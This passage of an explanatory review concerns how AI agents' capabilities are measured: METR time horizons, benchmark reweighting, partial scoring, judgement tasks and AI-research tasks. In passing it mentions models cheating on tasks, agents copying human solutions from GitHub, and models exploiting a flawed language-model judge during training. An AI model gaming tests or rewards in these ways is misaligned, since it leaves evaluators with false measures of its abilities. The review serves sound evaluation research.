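where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of attempts at each, ρ is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, and τ² measures how much that chance varies between tasks. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. If all ten tasks are coin flips for the agent, six attempts at each reduce the margin from 31 points to 13. If the agent always passes five tasks and always fails the other five, the margin stays at 31 points however many attempts it makes. METR's data are closer to the second case, since an agent's attempts at a task usually have the same outcome.

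Estimating a separate time horizon for each subject takes even more data, because each subject must have both short and long tasks. METR's confidence intervals are already wide. For a subject with a quarter of the task families, the interval would be about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, typically from a quarter of the estimate to four times it. A small sample could still show differences of several orders of magnitude, which METR expects across all economically valuable tasks, but it could not show a twofold difference between debugging and training models.

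### Reweighting to match another job

With a pass rate for each kind of task, an analyst can recompute the average using the task shares of a different job. In this invented example, the benchmark consists mostly of coding, while the research-like job involves more judgement:

| Kind of task | Pass rate | Share of benchmark | Share of research-like job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to a clear specification | 80% | 70% | 30% |
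| Debugging experiments | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Choosing what to try next | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Average pass rate | | 67% | 43% |

The benchmark average is 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 67%. With the research-like shares, the average is 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 43%.

Reweighting can also change which agent scores higher. An agent with pass rates of 70%, 50% and 30% would score 62% on the benchmark, five points lower than the first agent, but 48% on the research-like mix, five points higher. In practice, the order is often more stable. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Doubling the weight of the scientific subjects changed the models' scores but not their ranking. However, this was a mild reweighting of a knowledge test, and the ranking could change for agents whose strengths differ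 more, or for a job that differs more from the benchmark.

The reweighted average often depends heavily on a few tasks. If the benchmark in the example has 100 tasks, only ten involve choosing what to try next, and the agent passes one of those ten. If it passed three instead, its benchmark average would rise by two points, to 69%, but its reweighted average would rise by eight points, to 51%.

Reweighting also assumes that the benchmark's tasks of each kind resemble those in the job. If debugging takes longer in real research than in the benchmark, the 50% pass rate is probably too high. An analyst could allow for this by matching tasks on both kind and length, but each group would then contain few tasks. With three kinds of task and five ranges of length, METR's 228 tasks would average 15 per group, and each group would draw on about five task families.

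Reweighting the results can't show how an agent would do on a kind of work that the benchmark doesn't test. Suppose the three kinds of work in the table make up 80% of the research-like job, and the other 20% is communication, which is untested. The agent's average on the whole job could be anything from 34%, if it always fails at communication, to 54%, if it always succeeds. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts at the same tasks can't correct an unrepresentative mix either.

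### Which features make a task hard?

A task's subject may not be a good guide to its difficulty. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found that the software project a task comes from explains only 7% of the variation in difficulty between tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A finer approach is to label each task with features that might affect its difficulty, then test whether those features predict failure among tasks of the same length.

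Results could plausibly be broken down by the task features that researchers have used to explain where agents do well. Current agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, which researchers call a "capabilities spike". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes the spike as software engineering that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite because MirrorCode's tasks have precise specifications, or because AI companies already train models on similar tasks.

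One analyst tested these ideas on METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, using METR's data and software. The analyst placed GPT-5.4 in each task's computing environment and had it answer about 25 yes-or-no questions. These included whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether it could solve the task by combining known approaches, and whether the task resembled tasks that models train on.

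The analyst controlled for task length by comparing each model's success rate on a task with the rate METR's curve predicted for a task of that length. If the curve predicts 60% and the model succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the task is 30 percentage points harder than expected for its length. The analyst averaged these differences across four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and checked whether tasks with a given feature were unusually easy or hard for their length.

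Almost none of the features had a clear effect. The analyst had named the three most promising ones in advance, and all three had small effects with wide margins of error, one of them in the direction opposite to the one predicted. Among the other features, only having known approaches that were sufficient made tasks significantly easier, and that result was barely significant and appeared on only one of three measures.

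The analyst still believes that the spike exists and suggests several reasons why the study missed it:

- METR's tasks are nearly all software tasks that a program can grade, so they may not vary enough in the features that matter.
- Yes-or-no labels are crude, some of the definitions were vague, and GPT-5.4 had no reference solutions to help it judge how much new thinking a task required.
- The human times are imprecise, and an error in a task's length makes the task look unusually easy or hard.
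- A model that cheats gets a score of zero, even on a task it could have solved honestly.
- Several features may matter at once and tend to occur together.

The narrow range of tasks seems especially important, because a study can't measure the effect of automatic checking if nearly every task has it. The margins of error are also too wide to rule out effects large enough to matter. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the popular explanations of the spike, and there is good evidence here that METR's suite is poorly suited to testing them.

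More detailed task descriptions may work better. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts an agent's success on individual coding tasks from the text of the request, the tests, the reference solution and the surrounding code. But a description can predict failure without explaining it. If agents fail more often on tasks with long reference solutions, the reason could be that these tasks require more code, that the requests are vague, or that the changes affect unfamiliar parts of the program.

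### Separating length from what comes with it

Length itself is a feature that comes with many others. There are at least five possible reasons why agents do worse on longer tasks:

- Longer tasks tend to be less clearly defined and to require more judgement. A one-minute task may be a ten-line function, while a month-long one may involve finding out what a client wants.
- Longer tasks may need specialised knowledge that is difficult to look up.
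- Longer tasks take more steps, and each step brings some chance of a random mistake.
- Long runs may be unlike anything in a model's training. Once a model's own mistakes are part of the text it is working from, it may also become more likely to make others.
- Longer tasks require an agent to manage its time and computing power, and to abandon approaches that aren't working.

These explanations have different implications for research. If long tasks are hard because they are vague, an agent might manage a long but routine research job that looks out of reach given its time horizon. It would fail at the same job if long tasks are hard because long runs go wrong. Lack of specialised knowledge seems the least likely explanation for METR's suite, since models have extensive knowledge of its subjects. Random mistakes surely play a part, but the simplest version of that explanation doesn't account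 for why agents' horizons differ so much between fields.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a human, but concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curve can't support this conclusion, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern.

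For example, suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in every hour, and the other half carry a 5% risk. An agent would complete 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. Someone who assumed that all the tasks were alike would conclude that the risk falls from 27.5% in the first hour to about 15% in the third, even though it stays constant within each task.

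Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose testing the parts of a long task separately. Suppose a task consists of four repairs, and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts with everything before it done correctly. If the repairs are no harder in sequence, the agent should complete all four 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. A success rate of 41% would then be no sign of a special weakness at long tasks. If the agent in fact completes all four only 10% of the time, something else is making the long task harder. Peng and colleagues define the "horizon residual" as

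ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

which is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, in this example. A residual of zero means that the separate repairs fully predict the result, and a negative one means that the agent does better on the whole task than on its parts, perhaps because it can go back and correct mistakes.

Comparisons of this kind suggest that agents' earlier work often makes later steps harder. Peng and colleagues describe ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier ones in the chain had been fixed correctly, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In nearly half of their failures on later bugs (318 of 663), the same agents could fix the bug when they started from code in which the earlier bugs had been fixed correctly.

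Measuring a residual accurately takes many runs. For a four-part task, with 20 runs of each repair and 20 of the whole task, the approximate error formula from Peng and colleagues gives a 95% margin of 1.39 on the residual of 1.41. Even after these 100 runs, the residual would be barely distinguishable from zero.

The residual also depends on how the evaluator divides the task. An agent that starts partway through learns what the earlier steps were and that they are finished. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them. Open-ended research may have no agreed set of steps.

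Even a reliable residual doesn't identify the cause. In SWE-Marathon, agents condensed their record of earlier work in 71 runs, and none of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing may have removed important details, or agents may have condensed mostly in runs that were already going badly. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same tasks with and without condensing.

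Zhao ran a controlled experiment of this sort on a much simpler task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through a chain of sums in which each step used the previous result. The first 24 steps were identical whether the chain had 24 steps or 48. The model got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

In a later experiment with the same model, most of this effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, and very little came from asking for more steps. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the effect was larger, and the lists accounted for about half of it. "Length" can therefore mean how much an agent has to read as well as how much it has to do. These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for leading agents writing software.

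### Scoring parts of a task

Evaluators can learn more from each run if the grader gives credit for partial progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the study of sub-agents, has 46 tasks in nine categories, such as reproducing experiments, scientific computing and interactive games. A program scores each subtask between 0 and 1 and calculates the overall score as

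R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

where each r is a subtask's score and each w is its weight. The weights are equal by default, though the final goal sometimes counts for more. An agent passes if R is at least 0.95.

The developers ran 17 models, none from the current generation, on all 46 tasks. Of the 782 runs, 6.4% passed, 30.8% achieved almost nothing, and 62.8% made some progress that a pass-or-fail score would not show. Grok 4.5 did best, passing 13 tasks. Kimi K2.6 passed none but came close on five.

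The partial scores also help explain why agents failed. In 79% of the failed runs, the agent was still working when its 90 minutes ran out. Most of these runs were far from finished, with average scores of 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model. In another 14 runs, the agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75, apparently believing that it had finished. More time might help in the first case, but agents that stop too soon need to get better at checking their own work. The distinction matters for research because an unfinished analysis may go unnoticed until much later.

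An agent can earn partial credit without producing anything useful. If a task has three easy subtasks and a difficult fourth, all equally weighted, an agent can score 0.75 without completing the difficult one. Doubling the weight of the fourth subtask would reduce that score to 0.6. Scores on later subtasks can also be misleading, since an agent may score zero on the final analysis only because it never got that far.

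When agents work under a time limit, differences in speed can look like differences in skill. In the sub-agent study, no agent fully rebuilt any of the 50 sampled ProgramBench programs. Without sub-agents, Codex passed an average of 54% of each program's tests, while Claude Code passed 2%. But Codex took 23 minutes on average and Claude Code took 39, close to the 40-minute limit, so the gap might have been much smaller with more time.

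Small samples remain a problem even when tasks are split into subtasks. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has about five tasks per category. Ten subtask scores from one task describe that task in more detail, but they are much less informative about the category than scores from ten different tasks.

### Statistical models that share information

When there are only a few tasks of one kind, an analyst can improve the estimate by using the results on other kinds, a method called partial pooling. The estimate for each kind is a weighted average of its own pass rate and the overall pass rate:

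estimate = w × own pass rate + (1 − w) × overall pass rate

The weight w on a task type's own pass rate is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the typical difference in pass rate between types and e is the standard error of that type's pass rate. Suppose an agent passes 60% of all tasks but three of ten design tasks. If s and e are both about 15 points, w is 0.5 and the estimate for design is 45%, halfway between 30% and 60%. With 90 design tasks and the same 30% pass rate, e would be about 5 points, w would be 0.9, and the estimate would be 33%.

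Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but if agents are unusually bad at one kind of work, it makes them look better at that work than they are. This distortion is largest when there are few tasks of that kind. It matters for research automation because judgement tasks are rare in current benchmarks and likely to be unusually hard.

Item-response models, the exam methods that Fithian and Nguyen applied to METR's data, estimate a difficulty for every task, but most give each agent a single ability score. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted such a model to 250 computer-security tasks and estimated that even the strongest agent would fail 66 of the tasks more often than not. The model helps identify difficult tasks, but it can't show that one agent is better at finding flaws while another is better at fixing them.

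Fithian and Nguyen's version also allows for task families that are unusually easy or hard. They say that users of time horizons should ask, among other things, whether a single ability is enough, and they assume in their own analysis that it is.

One underlying ability is clearly not enough to explain models' results on some collections of tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single ability explained 47% of the variation in results, while three explained 77%. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a third that penalises excessive refusal. Averaging all three would therefore partly cancel out a real difference between models. A benchmark that combines coding with research judgement could have the same problem, although the eight studied here are not agent benchmarks.

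Bulut applied a related model to 166 public agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. It divides each agent's ability into parts due to the language model, the scaffold that runs it, and the particular combination of the two. Across all the runs, the language model accounted for 53% of the differences in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the combination for 9%.

Bulut doubts the figure for scaffolds because 93 of the 111 language models appeared in only one scaffold, so their effects can't be separated from the scaffold's. In a subset of 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped more, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. The language model's share could still be anywhere from 54% to 93%, but the shares on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, were similar (88%, 8% and 4%).

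The same problem could distort a comparison between types of task. If companies test coding with their best scaffold and research judgement with a basic one, the gap between the two skills will look too large. In principle, an analyst could extend Bulut's model by giving each agent a separate ability for each type of task and partially pooling those abilities. But this would work only if the agents attempted every type in comparable scaffolds and had different strengths. If every new model improves at everything together, the analyst can't estimate the abilities separately.

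The small number of agents is another limit. Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues' warning that 30 test takers are too few to estimate individual tasks' difficulty well, and the METR data that Fithian and Nguyen analysed cover only 26 models.

### What a benchmark report would need to publish

Outside analysts could use all these methods if evaluators published the following:

| What to publish | What others could do with it |
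|---|---|
| The result of every attempt, with the exact model, scaffold, and time and token limits | Calculate margins of error and separate the model from the scaffold |
| The subject, family and human time of each task, and whether the time is measured or estimated | Calculate horizons by subject and reweight by both kind and length |
| Labels for each task's features, with the instructions for assigning them | Test which features predict failure at a given length |
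| The score and weight of each subtask, and the reason each run ended | Try other weights and distinguish slow agents from those that stop too soon |
| Saved starting points partway through each task | Compare the parts of a task with the whole |
| The rule for choosing tasks, and what it excluded | Judge which jobs the results apply to |

Some of the data needed for this breakdown are already public. METR's data include individual attempts, and the SWE-bench team publishes the result of every submitted run on every task. However, the records are sometimes incomplete or inconsistent. The language model is undisclosed for 34 of the 166 SWE-bench runs that Bulut used. Bulut had to discard two others because their files didn't match their reported scores. One had every task marked as a failure, although its reported pass rate was 69.6%.

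A rule for choosing tasks is harder to provide. METR revised its suite in January without such a rule, and afterward wrote that the work had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. Without that definition, an analyst can reweight METR's existing tasks but can't tell what the original average was supposed to represent.

Evaluators should also report how often their graders are wrong for each type of task. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from hand-written tests, but with 32.4% of those from tests that came with pull requests. If a benchmark uses one kind of test for new features and the other for bug fixes, an apparent difference in the agents' ability at the two tasks could come entirely from the tests.

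Publishing the tasks would allow developers to train models on them. However, most of these analyses need only results and labels, which evaluators could release under anonymous task numbers. The main exception is testing the parts of a task separately. This requires access to the task, so evaluators would have to do it themselves or let trusted outsiders do it.

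## What happens on tasks that a program cannot score?

A verifiable task is one whose success a program can check, for example with tests or a numerical score. For a judgement task, an expert has to assess the work, or its worth becomes clear only later. Nearly all long benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, so the evidence on judgement tasks is thinner and more recent. Much of it also comes from METR.

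### Messy tasks with an automatic score

Kwa and colleagues rated each task's messiness by counting how many of 16 features of real work it has, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation or the need to coordinate in real time.

The tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even the messiest task in the suite was less messy than ordinary research.

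To separate messiness from length, they compared the success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about eight percentage points. If agents complete 60% of two-hour tasks with a messiness score of 3, they should complete about 36% of two-hour tasks with a score of 6. The same trend would give 12% at a score of 9, but the suite has no tasks that messy, so nobody knows whether the trend holds there.

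Agents improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness makes them reach a given level of performance later, though it doesn't slow their improvement. But a program scored all of these tasks. The messiness ratings therefore show how agents cope with awkward conditions when the goal is fixed, and are much weaker evidence about work where people have to decide what counts as a good result.

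### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

In August 2025, METR studied whether automatic scoring makes AI agents look more useful than they are. It suspected this after a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Many of their tasks took about an hour, roughly the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown was surprising.

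METR's *Research Update* used 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two projects in the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR checked that the descriptions were clear and required no private knowledge, and set up a working computing environment for each issue.

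An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted the issues without seeing the original developers' tests. It passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR left out runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

METR's reviewers then read one solution for each of 15 issues and judged whether a maintainer could merge it, meaning add it to the project, without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that passed the tests. The reviewers found these problems:

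| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in the main function, the problems were about as common in solutions that passed as in those that failed. The comparison is rough because there were so few solutions, but it suggests that a test score is a poor measure of documentation, for example, even when it is a good measure of the core logic.

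Four passing solutions are also too few to show that passing solutions are never mergeable. Even if half of all passing solutions were mergeable, a random sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. The full set of 15 is stronger evidence, because METR would probably have found at least one mergeable solution if more than about 18% of this agent's solutions were mergeable.

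The solutions still had some value. METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The maintainers had averaged 78 minutes for the whole job. On those figures, an agent with a success rate of zero could save almost half the time. The estimates are very rough, however, and the reviewers made them by comparing each solution with the finished human version. A developer without that version would first have to find out what was wrong, which could take up much of the time saved.

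Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% pass rate in the study, on issues averaging 1.3 hours, is close to what its one-hour horizon predicts. METR concluded that the core logic of these issues was no harder than that of HCAST tasks taking about an hour; the difference was in the standard that finished work had to meet.

That standard varies between projects. Both of METR's projects were large and mature, with hundreds of contributors, and projects like these depend on consistent documentation and tests. Much research code is different because a researcher may run a script for one experiment and then discard it. Poor formatting matters little in such a script, but an error in its core functionality could invalidate the experiment. One of the four solutions that passed the tests had an error in its core functionality. METR's results may therefore overstate how much poor code quality holds back research, though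 a company's shared training code probably has to meet standards like those of a mature project.

### How far code quality has improved

Newer models often meet a reviewer's standard. On Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 61.8% of tasks when only behaviour is scored and 39.3% when the code's quality must also be acceptable. About 64% of its working solutions pass the quality check, whereas none of the four working solutions in METR's study did. However, a language model judges quality on Senior SWE-Bench, and its standard is probably more lenient than a maintainer's.

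Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark called *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that grades each change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model.

The tasks, agents and standards all differ, so the rise from none of 15 to about half is not a measured trend. METR also used a basic scaffold and thought that more specialised tools or better examples in the prompt might have improved its results. Still, a score near 50% would be surprising if test-passing code had a fixed defect that further training could not remove. Models have evidently improved a lot in little more than a year on work that an experienced developer can read and judge the same day, though they still fail about half the time.

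### METR's report of November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning almost too easy for the best models. The suite's replacement, Time Horizon 2, appeared in the capability report that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20. That report also covers judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research.

Progress on the verifiable tasks remained very fast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. That doubling time is between the two that METR calculated in January on its previous suite, 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for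 those released since 2024.

The new level is also roughly in line with the old trend. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in a little over six months. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different suites and the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

If the working week is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, and success falls with task length at the usual rate, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours. Someone who needs reliable results could then delegate a day's work of this kind, but not a week's.

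Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes. Suppose the estimates for week-long tasks are double the true times, but the estimates for tasks of a few hours are right. An apparent tenfold rise over a year would then be fivefold, and the doubling time would be about five months instead of 3.6.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

One of METR's judgement tasks, designing AI evaluations, comes from its own research, so its staff are well placed to recognise a good design. They can also object to flaws that no one thought to check for in a scoring program, such as a test that runs perfectly but measures something uninteresting.

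METR's staff found none of the designs useful, yet Newsroom America reports that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile if the bar means usefulness to METR, so it likely means that a design is acceptable overall, even if METR would not choose to build it. Either way, models have improved noticeably at the task but have not yet replaced the people who do it.

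That improvement is hard to express as a growth rate. On a coding task, a horizon that rises from one hour to ten has grown tenfold, but the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be large or small, depending on where the raters set the thresholds, which they may change as they see better designs.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The skill is relevant to AI research because a researcher constantly has to tell a good argument from a plausible bad one, often before any experiment could settle the matter. The test has an unavoidable weakness, however. Philosophy has no answer key, so a model's scores have to be compared with experts' opinions, and a model that disagrees with them may occasionally be right.

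METR has only a few judgement tasks, and each result takes expert time, so estimates are imprecise. If experts read ten designs from a model and found none useful, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 designs, and someone would have to read that many carefully for every new model. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

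### The case for a lasting gap

The two sides in the dispute over judgement tasks accept most of these results. They disagree about how models will improve from here.

Those who expect a lasting gap point to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, which they can easily do on a huge number of problems when a program supplies the score. Newsroom America explains that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If most of the recent progress comes from training on tasks that a program can score, judgement may improve much more slowly than coding.

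Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately sought improvement and a program can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a newer version of the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Models work on it without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the WeirdML V2 data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

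If progress on WeirdML really has been slower, checkability alone doesn't determine how fast models improve, because a program scores WeirdML too. A more precise explanation would be that models improve fastest on what developers train them to do. Developers have mostly chosen checkable work so far, but they could choose differently.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for features that make METR's tasks unusually easy or hard for agents. It found almost no clear effects, and treats this as moderate evidence that simple, measurable properties don't describe agents' strengths well. "Verifiable" may be shorthand for several advantages that tend to occur together, such as clear instructions, plentiful training examples and quick feedback.

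Company records offer some support for a lasting gap. Naam calculates that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. However, real work differs from a benchmark in many ways besides needing judgement, and five months is a short time to measure a trend.

### The case for a delay

On the other reading, agents' performance on judgement tasks is following the same path as their performance on coding tasks, but is some way behind. The messiness results support this reading, as do the progress in code quality and the improvement of evaluation designs within a year. Even in the 2025 study, METR's reviewers saw agents make decent but incomplete progress towards goals such as good documentation, and thought these skills might be improving at a similar pace to core coding.

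Developers may also be able to replace the scoring program with a language model that grades work against written criteria, and use the grade as the reward. METR identified whether such judges give useful feedback on subjective work as an important question for how long the gap would last. If they do, the lack of an automatic test is much less of an obstacle.

METR's philosophy task is directly relevant to this proposal, because a model that judges arguments worse than people do will give flawed training feedback. If the judge picks the better of two essays 70% of the time and its mistakes are random, they largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, and training still improves the model. But if the judge consistently prefers confident essays to careful ones, the mistakes add up, and more training makes the model better at sounding confident. The judge's average agreement with people therefore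 matters less than whether the model being trained can find and exploit the cases where they disagree.

Code quality is a favourable case for this kind of training because a project has written rules and thousands of past changes that maintainers accepted or rejected, which make a judge's errors fairly easy to find. There is no comparable record of good and bad research directions, because researchers seldom pursue the ideas they reject, and a good idea can fail due to a bug or a lack of computing power.

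METR also raised the possibility that some human standards may matter less to AI. Agents have more memorised knowledge and better short-term memory than people, so they might need less documentation. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because documentation and tests seem useful to anyone working on a large, complex project. If it were true, maintainers' verdicts would understate how much work agents could do among themselves.

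### Original ideas in mathematics

An older argument for a lasting gap was that AI can carry out known methods but can't produce original ideas. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against it. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The central idea was evidently simple enough for people to understand and improve quickly, but nobody had found it before.

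Anthropic also produced a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which describes how an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. In November, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

These results weaken the popular idea that agents do best at work that is easy to check and needs little novelty. Mathematics is easy to check, but it does need novelty. An AI system that can propose thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail can find ideas that generations of experts missed. A general inability to think of anything new is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle to research judgement.

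Mathematics does not test other parts of judgement, however. People had already chosen these problems as important and stated them precisely enough that everyone would recognise a solution. The correctness of a proof also doesn't depend on its author's budget. An AI researcher usually has to choose between vaguer questions with limited computing power, and an experiment can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. Success on the hypothesis is therefore better evidence of an ability to find answers than of an ability to decide which questions deserve a large computing budget.

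### What would distinguish the two readings

The two readings imply different time horizons. Suppose that experts could set a pass mark for judgement tasks, and that a model had a horizon of 40 hours on verifiable tasks and two hours on judgement tasks. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the judgement horizon would stay about 16 months behind. A year later the horizons would be about 400 and 20 hours. The ratio would still be 20 to one, but models would be doing judgement work that they could not do a year earlier. If the judgement horizon instead doubled only once a year, it would be four hours by then, and the ratio would be 100 to one.

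A fivefold difference after a year, between 20 hours and four, should be measurable in principle. If the confidence intervals were as wide as those for METR's coding horizons, evaluators could barely distinguish two estimates that far apart. The intervals would be much wider with only a few judgement tasks, and evaluators might need two or three years of results to tell the readings apart. By then the answer would be less useful to anyone deciding how to prepare.

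Both readings may also be right, but about different kinds of work. When experts can assess a result soon after it is finished, as with code or an evaluation design, developers can collect their judgments and train models on them. The improvements of the past year are all of this kind. If a result's value only becomes clear months later, experts have to predict it. An evaluation that looks useful on paper, for example, may turn out to measure nothing of interest once someone runs it. A model trained on such predictions would learn to propose projects that experts find promising, including those they are wrong about.

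## How do agents perform on tasks taken from AI research?

Several groups have tested agents on research tasks, such as training a model faster or answering a question that a research team was already studying. The experiments differ mainly in how much they leave to the agent. The most specified ones provide working code and a program that scores every attempt, while the most open ones provide a research question and ask for a paper that experts will judge.

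### Seven problems with a score

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with people on seven machine-learning problems, such as speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) and training GPT-2 to answer questions. People and agents worked under the same conditions, with a starting solution, a way to score their progress, and a machine with one to six H100s (Nvidia graphics processors used for AI). Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Most attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat METR's own strong solution.

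The result depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were split across several separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. The human score at 32 hours was therefore the best result from four experts who each worked eight hours.

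Counting only the best attempt helped the agents of the time. Most of their solutions achieved nothing, but a few were excellent, and the agents produced solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. On the kernel problem, both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat all nine experts who tried it. Taking the best of many attempts works only if someone can easily identify the best one, as was possible here with the scoring program.

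Agents have since improved so much that the benchmark has little room left to measure further progress. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates from METR's later runs, in which the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours. In these runs, o1-preview passed 1% of attempts, GPT-5 passed 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97%. The 1% pass rate is consistent with the 2024 result, because an agent can outscore people who have two hours and still score far below people who have eight.

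A score of 97% shows that an agent can reliably match an expert's day of work on problems like these. But the benchmark has only seven problems, and they have been public since 2024. Wijk and colleagues also point out that these problems are smaller than real research engineering problems, with clearer goals and quicker feedback.

### Grading ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The clock stops when the model's prediction error on a sample of web text falls to a set level. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup. An agent that enters the contest therefore competes with nearly two years of accumulated work.

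In April 2026, METR analysed how original the improvements were. One of its researchers, with help from Claude Code, graded the depth of the idea behind each record:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training) |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | Giving every layer of the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
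| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the amount of data per training step in three phases |
| Shallow | Using an existing library or changing a setting | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library |

Most of the speedup came from shallow and moderate ideas, which together made training about 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas added a factor of only about 1.5, and more than half of that came from Muon. It cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. An agent could therefore have repeated most of the contest's progress without any deep ideas. However, a deep idea can be far more valuable outside the contest. Developers later used Muon to train the large commercial models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

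Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR graded all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and classed them as imported or adapted from existing work. This is weak evidence that agents lack original ideas, because contributors invented only a third of the ideas behind the records after the first 20. Four of those records picked at random would include no invented idea about 20% of the time.

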